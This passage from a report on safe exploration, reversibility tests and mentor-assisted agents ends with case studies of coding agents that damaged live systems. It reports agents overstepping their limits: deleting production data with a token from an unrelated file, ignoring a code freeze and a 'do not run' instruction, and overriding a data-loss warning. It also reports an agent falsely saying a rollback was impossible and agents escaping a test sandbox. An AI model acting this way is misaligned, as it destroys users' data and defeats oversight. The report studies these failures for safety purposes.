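| Leave No Trace, which learns a reset policy | 58.5% | 6.1% |
| RAC, learned during training | 35.1% | 4.0% |
| SAVMPC | 0% | 0% |
| Oracle shield | 0% | 0% |

In pole balancing, SAVMPC's final reward was about the same as the oracle's. In the driving task it averaged 843, compared with 782 for the oracle and 968 for RAC.

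The distance permitted in the second step matters a great deal. In 300,000 random runs of up to ten steps among obstacles, SAVMPC disagreed with the true safety limits 264,064 times at a distance of 0.075 and 27,974 times at 0.15, always by being too cautious. But a larger distance weakens the proof, because a robot just inside a sinkhole may be very close to where it stood just outside. The planner could then accept a "return" that never leaves the sinkhole.

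The simulator, like a staging server, has to model the dangerous step correctly. If D leaves the backups intact in the simulator but deletes them in reality, the planner will find a recovery plan that fails in reality.

Some AI agents that work through software tools rely on a written list of undo steps. In *POLAR*, by Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), a person records which tool reverses which, and what is lost in the reversal. Before each call that would change something, POLAR looks for a sequence that would undo it, scores the sequence by its weakest step and blocks the call if the score is below 0.80. In tests with six language models on three kinds of customer-service task, average task reward rose in 8 of the 18 combinations. It often fell for stronger models and in retail tasks. Reward doesn't measure how much harm POLAR prevented, and Kang and colleagues stress that a listed undo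 sequence doesn't prove recovery will work. *WebOperator* (2025) describes a cruder check. Its web agent treats a request as potentially destructive if it is of a type that usually changes a server's data, such as POST or DELETE.

### Irreversible isn't the same as dangerous

Even a perfect test of reversibility would sometimes be wrong about danger. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares an agent that breaks a vase while crossing a room with one that breaks eggs for an omelette. Neither agent can undo what it did, but the omelette requires broken eggs. A strict rule against irreversible steps would also stop the maintenance agent from clearing temporary files or sending an email. Krakovna and colleagues therefore prefer a penalty that a large enough reward can outweigh.

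A simple penalty for irreversibility is also flawed because it is the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. After the first, the penalty gives the agent no reason to spare the rest. An alternative, relative reachability, measures the share of states that the agent's action has made unreachable. Suppose a server holds three databases, each either present or erased, which gives eight possible states. Erasing one database makes four of the eight unreachable, for a penalty of 0.5, and erasing all three makes seven unreachable, for a penalty of 0.875.

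This measures how many possibilities the agent has closed off but not how much they matter. If one of the three items were a temporary file, erasing it would also count as a loss of 0.5. To give the database more weight, someone has to label it as more important, which the return test was supposed to make unnecessary.

An agent penalised for making its starting state unreachable may interfere with other people. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' test environments, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a customer who will eat it. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so the agent takes the dish off the belt to avoid the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues prevent this by comparing the result of each action with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at that step.

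Reversible steps can do harm too. If the agent takes the server offline for an hour, restarting it doesn't bring back the customers who left. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, point out that an action can do serious harm before anyone compensates for it. They also class sending content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the message, because people may already have read it. SAVMPC's guarantee doesn't cover harmful steps that can be reversed, because Pflueger and Everett assume that an agent can never get out of an unsafe state.

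Undoing a step can itself cause damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, restoring a saved copy of a file brought back its original contents exactly but erased any edits somebody else had made since. A merging procedure kept those edits when they were in a different paragraph from the agent's, and stopped for a decision when the two overlapped.

### Commands that nobody has tried

If nobody has run D, learned return tests have the same weakness as learned shields. PAINT has no labelled states from after D, and there are no paired observations of the server before and after D. Moldovan and Abbeel's agent would refuse D only if it already believed there was a substantial chance that it could not return afterwards.

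Like a safety critic, an event-order network would still give D a score based on the familiar command it most resembles. That might be A, since both delete files. The temporary folder fills up again after every cleaning, so "folder empty" comes after "folder full" about as often as before it, and A's score is close to 0.5. The agent's long experience of harmless deletion would then make D look reversible. If the network's input included the name of every file, the network would instead learn that the deleted files never return. The agent might then reject D, but it would also reject A, and the disk would fill up.

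## How far can a supervisor replace trial and error?

An administrator who knows what command D does can stop the agent from running it before anyone loses a database, as long as the agent asks first. But an agent that asks about every command saves no work, so its questions must become rare, with their number over T steps growing more slowly than T. The agent must also stay about as safe as the mentor who answers them.

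Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that without further assumptions, every agent whose questions to a mentor become rare is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, in some environments. This holds even where the mentor would be certain to avoid one.

### Why rare questions can fail

In one model, the agent sees an input at each step and either picks an action or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. An action's payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step if none has happened before. Multiplying the payoffs gives the probability of avoiding catastrophe throughout the run. The agent never observes the payoffs, so it learns only from the mentor's answers.

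Suppose the maintenance agent must choose between commands A and B, and its only input is how full the disk is, from 0 to 1, with every level equally likely. The range is divided into f equal sections. In each section, one command is safe and the other carries a small risk, and a separate coin toss decides which. The risk is zero at the edges of the section and rises to L/(2f) in the middle, where L is the maximum rate at which risk can change with the input. Because both commands are safe at the edges, the safe command can switch from one section to the next without breaking that limit. The supervisor's answer in one section therefore tells the agent nothing about any other.

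Suppose L is 1 and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million steps. With 10,000 sections, at least 9,000 never contain a question. The agent can only guess in those sections, and it picks the risky command on about 450,000 steps. The average risk each time is only 1 in 40,000, but these risks add up to about 11, and the chance of avoiding failure on all of them is about 1 in 77,000. The mentor never fails because it knows the safe command in every section.

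This works only with the right number of sections. With 500, the agent would have more than enough questions to ask in every section. With a million, each wrong choice would do so little harm that the same agent would survive about 88% of the time. The proof requires the number of sections, f, to grow faster than the number of questions but more slowly than T, and such an f always exists if questions become rare as T grows. Knowing L and all the inputs in advance doesn't help the agent.

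The construction needs more and more unrelated rules as T grows, but no real disk needs 10,000 of them, and no administrator could remember that many. The theorem therefore shows that, as well as a mentor, an agent needs some pattern in the mentor's behaviour that lets it apply one answer to many cases. It doesn't show that every agent with a human supervisor will fail.

### Two kinds of pattern

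Plaut and colleagues get their positive result by assuming two such patterns. One is a limit on how complicated the mentor's policy can be. The agent knows a class of candidate policies that includes the mentor's, and this class has a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs on which policies in the class can produce every possible combination of answers.

For example, suppose the mentor runs A whenever the disk is fuller than some level and B otherwise, but the agent doesn't know the level. For a single input, some threshold rules give A and others give B. But no threshold rule gives A at 30% and B at 60%, and the same is true of any other pair of inputs, so the VC dimension is 1. The class in the 10,000-section example has a VC dimension of 10,000.

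Even with a threshold rule, an adversary who chooses the inputs can defeat the agent by repeatedly picking levels between the highest one known to need B and the lowest one known to need A, so that the agent always has to guess. Plaut and colleagues rule this out by requiring the inputs to be spread out, so that at each step no set of inputs is more than 1/σ times as likely as under a fixed baseline, such as a uniform distribution. Alternatively, they allow any inputs but use a stricter measure of complexity, the Littlestone dimension, which is infinite for threshold rules on a continuous scale.

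The other pattern is local generalisation. If the mentor's policy is π and the payoff of action a in state s is μ(s, a), then for any two states s and s′

| μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, π(s′)) | ≤ L · distance(s, s′).

Both payoffs concern the same state, s. Under the condition, an agent that uses in s an answer the mentor gave in s′ adds risk of at most L times the distance between the two states. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a spot on an X-ray. If a doctor can safely ignore a 3 mm spot, ignoring a 3.1 mm one is probably safe too. On the server with L = 0.5, an agent that takes an answer the mentor gave at 80% full and reuses it at 81% adds at most half a percentage point of risk.

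If every departure from the mentor's choice were fatal, the agent would have to avoid every mistake to stay safe. Plaut and colleagues show that no agent that rarely asks the mentor questions can guarantee that, even when the mentor's policy is simple and the inputs are well spread out.

### Asking when the situation is unfamiliar

The algorithm combines an ordinary learner with a check for unfamiliar states. In the later version by Plaut and colleagues, which the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published in 2026, each step works as follows:

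1. The learned policy proposes a command. It takes a weighted vote among the candidate policies, each of which loses weight when it disagrees with an answer from the mentor.
2. The agent looks through its stored answers for those in which the mentor chose this same command, and finds the one from the most similar state.
3. If that state is further away than a limit ε, the agent asks, runs whatever the mentor chooses and stores the answer.
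4. Otherwise it runs the proposed command.

The agent also asks at random on a certain share of steps, whether or not the state is familiar, to correct the weights.

The second step uses only the mentor's answers that gave the same command the policy now proposes. Suppose the disk is 50% full, the mentor chose B at 49%, and the nearest level at which the mentor chose A is 90%. If the policy proposes B, the closest relevant answer is one percentage point away, so the agent can go ahead. If it proposes A, the closest is 40 points away, so the agent asks the mentor, even though it has been in almost the same state before.

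This rule handles D without anyone having to try it. If no stored answer is D, the agent treats the distance as infinite, so it asks the mentor every time its policy proposes D, and the mentor chooses something else. The agent never runs D on its own initiative, though it also never learns what D does. It learns to use C once the mentor has restarted the server a few times, which a shield that blocks every untried command would prevent.

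The learned policy limits how often the agent's choice differs from the mentor's, and the familiarity check limits the added risk each time to Lε. The safety proof multiplies these two limits to bound the total added risk. This bound shrinks to zero as T grows, and so does the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor.

This doesn't mean that the agent becomes safer as it gets older. The total can only go up during a run. It is lower for longer runs because the agent sets ε according to T, so an agent that plans to run for longer uses a stricter limit from the start. (A standard technique, in which the agent restarts its plan each time the run doubles in length, removes the need to know T.)

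### From staying safe to earning reward

The maintenance agent has to keep the server running well as well as avoid catastrophe, and its commands affect which states it reaches next. The later paper covers this case in environments with traps, no resets and infinitely many states. Its proof uses three reductions, each turning a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one.

- **From constant to occasional feedback.** Plaut and colleagues start with a standard learner that predicts the mentor's action and hears the right answer every time. If the class has VC dimension d and includes the mentor's policy, the learner makes on the order of d log T mistakes when inputs are well spread out. An agent that learns only from k random questions makes at most T/k times as many mistakes as the standard learner would make in k steps. If it asks on about 3% of steps, that factor is about 32.
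- **From occasional feedback to avoiding catastrophe.** The familiarity check makes each remaining mistake cheap.
- **From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward.** The algorithm stays the same. If its total added risk is at most R for every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation, then over T steps it earns at most (T + 1) · R less than the mentor would have earned from the same starting state.

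The third reduction is the surprising one, because an agent can usually avoid catastrophe and still achieve nothing. The proof separates the reward lost by choosing worse actions than the mentor would in the states the agent visits from the reward lost by ending up in worse states. The familiarity check keeps the first loss small. To bound the second, Plaut and colleagues apply local generalisation to the transition probabilities, so that reusing an answer from a nearby state changes the probabilities of the next state only slightly. The chance that the agent has drifted somewhere the mentor would not have gone is then at most R at any step. The agent loses at most 1 unit of reward for each step it spends there, so over T steps this loss is at most T · R.

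The agent never observes its payoffs, so its behaviour can't depend on what counts as a catastrophe. A single run therefore satisfies the safety bound for every definition of catastrophe that fits the assumptions. One such definition is "moving into a state that the mentor would probably have avoided".

The comparison is also stricter than asymptotic optimality, because the mentor and the agent start from the same point and act separately, so an early disaster counts against the agent for the rest of the run. But the agent only has to match the mentor, and it is not guaranteed ever to do better.

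### What a million steps would cost

In the 2026 version, when n numbers describe each state, the bound on the number of questions over T steps grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), and the bound on total added risk shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+2)). The table evaluates these expressions for a million steps. It leaves out constants and logarithms, so it shows how the bounds scale but can't be used to predict what a particular agent would do.

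| Numbers needed to describe a state | Familiarity limit ε | Questions | Total added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 32,000 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 100,000 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 320,000 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 530,000 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.87 | 930,000 | 0.9 |

In one dimension the agent acts without help on most steps, but in ten it asks the mentor for help on more than half of them, and the bound still allows a risk of about one half. The reward bound scales the same way, allowing the agent to fall short of the mentor by about 32,000 units out of a million in one dimension and 530,000 in ten.

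The agent needs a stored answer close to every state it might meet. With ε = 0.001, a scale from 0 to 1 has about 1,000 places to cover, while a ten-dimensional space has 10³⁰. The algorithm therefore has to count states as familiar even when they are much farther from a stored answer. Reducing the added risk to 1% takes a hundred million steps in one dimension and 10⁴⁴ in ten.

Describing a real server takes far more than ten numbers, including free memory, open connections, software versions and pending orders. Taken literally, the theorem guarantees almost nothing in that case. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are "only barely sublinear" when n is large. They point out that Ortner and Ryabko's 2012 regret bound for infinite state spaces has exactly the same exponent even though it assumes that every error is recoverable, so traps are not the cause.

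The factors left out of the table also matter. The logarithm of a million is about 14, which alone would raise the 0.03 in the first row to more than 0.4. The requirement that inputs be spread out is a bigger problem, because a disk's level hardly changes from one minute to the next. If it moves by at most 0.1 percentage points a minute, the next reading must fall in a band that covers 0.2% of the scale. The factor 1/σ is then at least 500, which puts the bound on the added risk above 1 and makes it useless. Rounding the level to whole percentages avoids this for threshold rules, because even an adversary could then force only about six mistakes on a learner that is told every answer.

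Practical agents may do much better than the worst case. The numbers that describe a server tend to move together, so its real states may fill only a small part of the space. Plaut and colleagues expect that an agent given initial data would not need to ask questions across the whole space, and many companies have years of administrators' logs that could supply this data.

They also describe the algorithm as not ready for practical use, partly because of how much computation it needs. The weighted vote runs over a finite sample of policies that approximates the whole class. For a VC dimension of 10 and a million steps, the standard bound on the sample's size is about 10⁷⁶ policies.

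### Asking until the hypotheses agree

An agent can also generalise without measuring distances. Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning gives the agent a finite list of N hypotheses, one of which must be true. Each describes both how the environment works and how the adviser, Kosoy's name for the mentor, behaves in it. The adviser must never enter a trap and must have a probability of more than ε of choosing a long-run optimal action in every state. (This ε has nothing to do with the familiarity limit.)

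At the start of each interval, the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks whether any hypothesis it has not ruled out implies that the adviser would never take that action in this state. If one does, the agent lets the adviser decide. Otherwise, as long as the true hypothesis has not been ruled out, the action is safe, because the adviser might take it and the adviser takes only safe actions.

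On the two servers with unlabelled commands, the two hypotheses differ on which command a safe adviser might run, so the agent delegates once and learns from the adviser's choice which hypothesis is true.

Kosoy's agent can take an action that nobody has demonstrated, in a state it has never visited, if the adviser might take that action under every hypothesis the agent has not ruled out. This rule is more permissive than the one Cohen and colleagues describe, in which the agent takes an action in a state only after seeing the adviser do so. The agent can also do much better than its adviser. Even if the adviser picks at random among safe actions, the agent's regret relative to the best possible policy is sublinear, which is a stronger standard than matching the adviser.

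To keep questions rare, the agent drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold η. This creates a small risk that it drops the true one, which Kosoy limits to η(N − 1). The number of delegations is on the order of

ln N / (ηε).

An agent with N hypotheses starts with ln N units of uncertainty. It delegates only when hypotheses with a combined probability of at least η disagree with the others about what the adviser might do, so each answer removes, on average, an amount of uncertainty on the order of ηε. With 10 hypotheses, η = 0.1% and ε = 10%, the risk of discarding the true hypothesis is at most 0.9%, and the number of delegations is on the order of 23,000. A lower η makes the agent safer but requires more delegations.

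If the agent plans over a million steps and everything else stays fixed, Kosoy's bound on delegations scales as the fourth root of a million, or about 32. That is a thousand times fewer than in the first row of the table. But the bound also grows as N^1.5, where N is the number of hypotheses. Ten unrelated yes-or-no facts about a server give 1,024 hypotheses, and N^1.5 is then about 33,000. Multiplying this by 32 gives about a million, which is the total number of steps, so the bound no longer guarantees that the agent ever works alone. Rich environments are a problem here too, although the difficulty now comes from the number of possible explanations instead of the number of dimensions.

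### Asking when there is something to learn

Cohen and colleagues' agent, Mentee, works with a far larger set of hypotheses, which includes every environment with computable probabilities. Like the pessimistic agent described earlier, it has a mentor whom it can ask to act, but it uses a different test. It asks according to how much it expects to learn. At each step, its probability of deferring is

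β = Σ over m ≥ 1 of Σ over k from 0 to m − 1 of [ 1 / (m²(m + 1)) ] · min{ 1, (η/m) · V(m, k) }.

Here V(m, k) is the amount of information about the environment and the mentor that the agent expected, k steps ago, to gain from watching the mentor for m steps. The constant η sets how readily the agent asks for help. The weights add up to 1, so β is always a probability. The sum covers every length m because some lessons take several steps. For example, an agent that watched only the first command of a backup would not learn how to restore one. Including the values from earlier steps (k > 0) makes the agent likely to keep watching until a lesson is complete.

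Mentee starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so it can learn only a finite amount, and its probability of asking its mentor falls to zero. Like the pessimistic agent, it eventually earns at least as much reward as its mentor would from the same position, but there is again no limit on how long this takes.

An approximation of Mentee ran on 10 × 10 grids with walls, traps and dispensers that gave a reward of 1 on 75% of visits. Each square had a 20% chance of holding a trap, which gave a reward of −30 forever once entered. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than three agents, including Inq, that explored for themselves until they fell into traps. It also collected more than its mentor, because it could return to a dispenser once it had found one. It deferred to the mentor on about 6.7%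 of steps.

This test was favourable because the mentor never made a mistake about traps and Mentee began with a correct list of what a square could contain. Even so, the result shows that a supervisor doesn't have to be good at the task, since a mentor who wanders aimlessly but knows what to avoid can be enough.

Mentee is the least safe of the three agents in principle. When it isn't deferring, it maximises its average expected reward, so it will accept a small chance of disaster for a large enough gain. Cohen and colleagues say that only its exploration is safe, and that poor generalisation could lead it to destroy itself while exploiting what it has learned.

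| Agent | When it asks | What it needs to know | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues | The proposed command has no stored answer from a similar state | A distance between states and a simple class containing the mentor's policy | Nearly as safe and as well rewarded as the mentor from the same start |
| Kosoy | A surviving hypothesis implies that the adviser would never take the action | A finite list containing the truth, and an adviser who avoids traps and sometimes acts optimally | Nearly as good as the best policy from the same start |
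| Mentee | More often when it expects to learn more | A class of environments and a class of mentor policies, each containing the truth | Eventually earns at least as much as the mentor from wherever it is; no overall safety |

### What the supervisor has to be like

All three agents depend on a competent mentor. Plaut and colleagues limit only the risk that the agent adds to the mentor's own, so a small risk in each of the mentor's commands still builds up over a long run. They think a high-stakes system should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such person exists, perhaps nobody should build the system. Kosoy requires an adviser who is always safe, because the agent treats anything the adviser might do as safe.

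Cohen and colleagues point out that people may avoid a dangerous series of actions simply because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and might not recognise the danger if they saw it. In such cases, learning from a human mentor's demonstrations protects an agent better than letting the mentor veto its proposals. An administrator who would never think of running a strange 20-step script could still approve it if the agent proposed it. Tools that ask a person to approve each command depend on that person recognising the danger. Where people can recognise risky actions as they arise, however, Cohen and colleagues prefer a veto because it interferes less with the agent's work.

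The mentor also has to be consistent. Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor follows a fixed policy with one action for each state, and that the agent can observe the state completely. Two administrators with different habits taking turns to answer would break these assumptions. So would one administrator whose answer depends on a customer's phone call that the agent doesn't know about. The agent then stores two conflicting answers for what it takes to be the same state.

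Somebody must also be available to answer the agent's questions. At one command a minute, a million commands take almost two years. In the one-dimensional case, the agent asks 32,000 questions over that time, or about 46 a day, which take under four hours to answer at five minutes each. Nearly all of these are random questions, whose answers the agent uses only to improve its policy. An administrator could probably answer them in a batch at the end of the day, although the proofs assume immediate replies. Questions about unfamiliar states need immediate answers, and in ten dimensions scaling gives about 410 a day of these alone, or 34 hours of work.

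In all of these models, the environment doesn't change while the agent waits for an answer. But a live server keeps taking orders and filling its disk. If a fault will corrupt the database in two minutes and the administrator needs five to reply, asking and waiting for the reply is itself a fatal choice. Liaw and Plaut's agent, which abstains when it has no mentor, doesn't solve this, because its safety depends on abstaining being harmless.

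The last shared assumption is that the agent can tell when it needs help. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm needs exact distances between states. They compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut notes that researchers have studied such detection widely for image classification but less for agents, where the safety risks are greatest. Kosoy's agent and Mentee instead need their hypotheses to include the true one, and updating the probabilities of a rich set of hypotheses is usually intractable.

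Errors in measuring distance can make the agent ask too often or too rarely. If its description of the server includes the exact time, every state is new and it may never stop asking. If the description leaves out something important, the agent will be confident when it shouldn't be. Suppose an administrator once answered a question by choosing D, to wipe an old server whose customers had all left. The agent now has a stored answer for D. If the live server has the same software, disk and load, and differs only in a billing entry that the agent cannot see, the two states are at distance zero, so the agent won't ask the next time its policy proposes D.

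## What has gone wrong when AI agents act on live systems?

AI agents already do the maintenance agent's job. Companies connect language models to their systems and let them run commands. A language model is a program that has learned to write text and computer code from large amounts of both. Some of these agents have deleted live databases and thousands of files. However, these agents learn differently from the agents in the theory.

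### What a language-model agent knows

After every step, the agents described so far update something such as a table of values or a set of hypotheses. A language-model agent does most of its learning before it starts work. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and these usually stay fixed while it works. Within a task, the agent learns from what it reads and tries, because each file it opens and each error message it receives becomes part of the text from which it produces its next command.

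This kind of learning is fast, but it disappears with the text of the session. An agent that sees a password fail will probably try something else. But if an agent erases a database on Monday, another with the same weights is just as likely to do so on Tuesday, unless somebody writes it a note or the developer trains a new version. Some companies write such notes in advance. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* describes "skills" that teach agents how the cloud provider Railway works, including what to check before they deploy software.

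The agent also starts with far more information than one facing four unlabelled commands. Its training text includes many warnings about commands that erase disks, so it would recognise D by name. It has much less information about the local system. Abdelwahab, who works for Railway, writes that agents often miss or misunderstand the difference between "staging" (the practice system) and "production" (the live one).

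On the two servers with unlabelled commands, the agent could learn nothing until it ran one. A language-model agent can usually look first, by listing a volume's contents or reading the documentation. In several of the incidents below, a harmless check would probably have supplied the missing fact, but nothing forces the agent to check. The theory's guarantees depend on an exact rule for when to act and when to ask, and a language model doesn't follow such a rule.

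### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. It kept its database with Railway and used the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The founder, Crane, gave the fullest account of what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which describes these steps.

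1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it ran into a credential mismatch, meaning login details that didn't match.
2. It decided to fix this by deleting a Railway volume, the storage that holds a service's data. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It searched for an API token, a password that lets programs give Railway instructions, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains.
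4. It sent a single request to delete the volume. Railway's system accepted the token and carried out the request without asking for confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds.
5. The volume held the production database. Its backups disappeared too, and the newest copy that PocketOS could find was three months old.

The deletion happened on Friday 24 April. Crane's post of 25 April dates it to "yesterday afternoon", and the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page gives the same date. One news report reproduced in the database gives the date as "Friday, April 25", but the 25th was a Saturday.

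On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those companies rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell PocketOS whether it could recover the data. By the time Crane published the post, the rental companies were working again from the old backup, with three months of records missing, although Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* calls the incident a 30-hour outage.

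Reports also disagree about whether the data were recovered. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, describes the missing months as a permanent loss, and the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* lists "significant data loss" without mentioning any recovery. Both are out of date. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Crane announced on Sunday 26 April that the data were back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces a message from Crane dated 27 April, a difference that time zones could explain. Abdelwahab confirms that the customer has all its data again.

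Crane and Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, both say the restoration took 30 minutes, while Computing reports that it took two days. The figures are compatible because Crane and Cooper count from when they made contact with each other, and Computing counts from the deletion.

The agent lacked at least three facts, most importantly that the volume held production data. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked whether production shared the volume.

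The agent also could not tell from the token's original purpose how much access the token gave. Crane didn't know either, and says that Railway offered no way to restrict a token. Abdelwahab disagrees, saying that narrower tokens existed, including some limited to a single environment, but that this one had access to the entire account. However, Abdelwahab accepts that Railway's setup process didn't make the choice obvious.

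The third fact was whether anyone could undo the deletion. A customer who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to cancel, but a deletion requested through the API took effect immediately. An agent that had watched a hundred deletions on the website would have learned correctly that those could be undone, but would have wrongly expected the same of this deletion, which went through the API.

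Even then, Railway could reverse the deletion. Crane had concluded from Railway's documentation that the backups were on the same volume as the data. Abdelwahab says the request made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. Whether an action is irreversible can therefore depend on who is acting. Neither the agent nor Crane could undo the deletion, but Railway's engineers could, because there were copies the agent didn't know about.

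### A live database in the scratch slot

On 28 July 2026, an agent running the newer model Claude Opus 5 reset another live database, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676*. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* that a developer had connected the agent directly to the database behind a personal website and allowed it to run commands and repair the database's structure by itself.

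The agent used Prisma, a tool for managing databases, to compare two versions of that structure. This comparison can require a "shadow" database, a scratch copy in which Prisma replays earlier changes, and the agent gave the live database's address as the shadow database's. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), written by the leader of the team that develops Prisma, explains that the tool wipes the shadow database at the start of every run without asking.

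All 22 tables were empty or gone within minutes. The site lost almost 130 entries about software tools, along with its users, reviews and ratings. Two tables were gone because Prisma rebuilt the database from outdated instructions that didn't include them. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources.

Antipov writes that the agent mistook production for a temporary environment. The command is also consistent with the agent knowing which database it was using but not what Prisma does to a shadow database. The command's name, "migrate diff", suggests a harmless comparison. Prisma's documentation warned against using the same address for the main and shadow databases, so the missing fact was again available in writing.

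Sometimes a settings file determines which database an agent connects to. Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* describes an agent that automatically read the production database's address from a settings file in its working folder. The command it ran would have done no damage if the file had contained a local address. Madden describes a similar case in which a request for one new database field ended with the loss of 87 tables because the settings pointed at production.

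### Folders that led somewhere else

In September 2026, a developer asked Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to repair software that analysed historical data on stock options. The agent was to copy the files it needed, fix and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) reports that the first ten of the eleven jobs went smoothly.

The eleventh was to rebuild the test copy. The copy contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like folders but point to another place on the disk, in this case to the live files. While clearing out the copy, the agent treated the junctions as ordinary folders and followed them. Besides the roughly 7,300 files it was meant to delete, it deleted 48,218 files from the live project in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. It also destroyed the stored history that the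 developer could have used to restore them. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that Reddit users criticised the developer for having no remote backup.

The agent knew that it was deleting files but believed they were copies, because it did not know where the mirror ended. The ten successful jobs were weak evidence that the eleventh was safe. Even if every job had carried a 10% risk of disaster, the agent would have had a 35% chance of completing the first ten safely. The eleventh job may also have been the first to involve junctions.

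Two months later, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted a year of lecture notes and the current syllabus, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*. Baude recovered the files through Dropbox, an online storage service. The agent blamed its own carelessness, so we can't tell from its explanation which fact, if any, it lacked.

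### When the agent already had the rule

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with an agent from Replit. He had declared a freeze and repeatedly told the agent not to change anything without permission, but it deleted the live database. The agent then told him that no rollback was possible, but he tried one and the rollback worked.

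The agent was wrong about whether anyone could undo the deletion, but that mistake doesn't explain why it ran the command. Its instructions already ruled out the command, whatever the database contained, so it didn't need a longer list of dangerous commands.

The September deletion also broke an instruction, since the developer had told the agent to leave the original files alone. But in that case the agent seems to have been trying to comply and didn't realise that its command would reach the originals. If it had known about the junctions, it would probably have removed only the links. The difference matters because most methods for safe learning deal with missing knowledge. They assume that the agent follows its own safety rule, such as asking a mentor about an unfamiliar command, so their proofs don't cover an agent that has the right rule and ignores it.

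PocketOS is a mixed case. The agent quoted a rule against running destructive commands in Git, a program that tracks changes to code, unless the user asks for them. Deleting a Railway volume isn't a Git command, so the agent didn't break the letter of the rule, but it plainly ignored the purpose. It also wrote that it had broken an instruction never to guess. Knowing what was on the volume might well have stopped it, but so would asking before deleting anything or using a token from an unrelated file.

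Crane also mentions a December 2025 case in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". Cursor's agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands. A Cursor employee attributed this to a critical bug in the feature meant to restrict the agent, so the software around the model had failed as well.

An error message can even show an agent how to override a warning. Madden notes that when Prisma stopped a risky command, its message named the option that would do this. An agent trying to finish its task could add that option, and Madden says this is how the request for one field led to the loss of 87 tables. That agent did not know where its settings pointed, but it also overrode a warning about data loss.

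Knowing the dangers matters even less when an agent deliberately leaves the system it is supposed to stay in. According to Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had broken out of a closed test environment, reached the internet without human direction and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### What the case reports can show

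The reports are good evidence of how these failures can happen because they don't rely only on the agents' accounts of themselves. Railway confirmed that its API deleted the volume immediately, and Prisma's developer confirmed that the tool wipes shadow databases without asking.

The agents' reasons for acting are much less certain. A language model asked why it deleted a database produces its explanation the same way it produces any other text, by writing something that fits the conversation so far. A full confession fits well after an angry question about lost data. It may be accurate, but it isn't a record of the process that led to the command. A short item in The Verge, *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”*, advises readers to treat some details with caution for this reason. Crane's record of the request shows which volume the agent deleted, but the only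 evidence that the agent expected the deletion to stay within staging is its own explanation.

The people who reported these incidents also had a stake in them. Crane had contacted lawyers and held Cursor and Railway responsible. Railway and Prisma both used their accounts to present safer products. That doesn't make any of them wrong. They agree on most of the facts and differ most about who was to blame.

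Selection bias is a larger problem, because dramatic failures are more likely to be reported. A developer's September post about losing 48,000 files drew more than 1,400 replies in five days before it disappeared from Reddit. When an agent checks a volume, finds production data and stops, it makes no news. Quiet damage, such as a few wrong entries in a table, may never be discovered.

The best-known count comes from the data-security company Cyera, in *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026). Halamish and Tokarev used an AI model to sort 7,246 public reports dated between September 2023 and May 2026, reviewed the results by hand and kept 344 that were relevant to businesses. They say that in 188 of those, an AI system did harm in a company's live systems without any attacker.

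That figure comes from a vendor, Cyera, which was launching a product for this problem two months later. The three main categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, which add up to 218, not 188. Some incidents may belong to more than one category, but Halamish and Tokarev don't say so. Their text and chart also divide the largest category, real-world damage, differently.

| Type of damage | Incidents in the text | Incidents in the chart |
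|---|---|---|
| Deleted data or code | 65 | 69 |
| Disrupted services | 30 | 30 |
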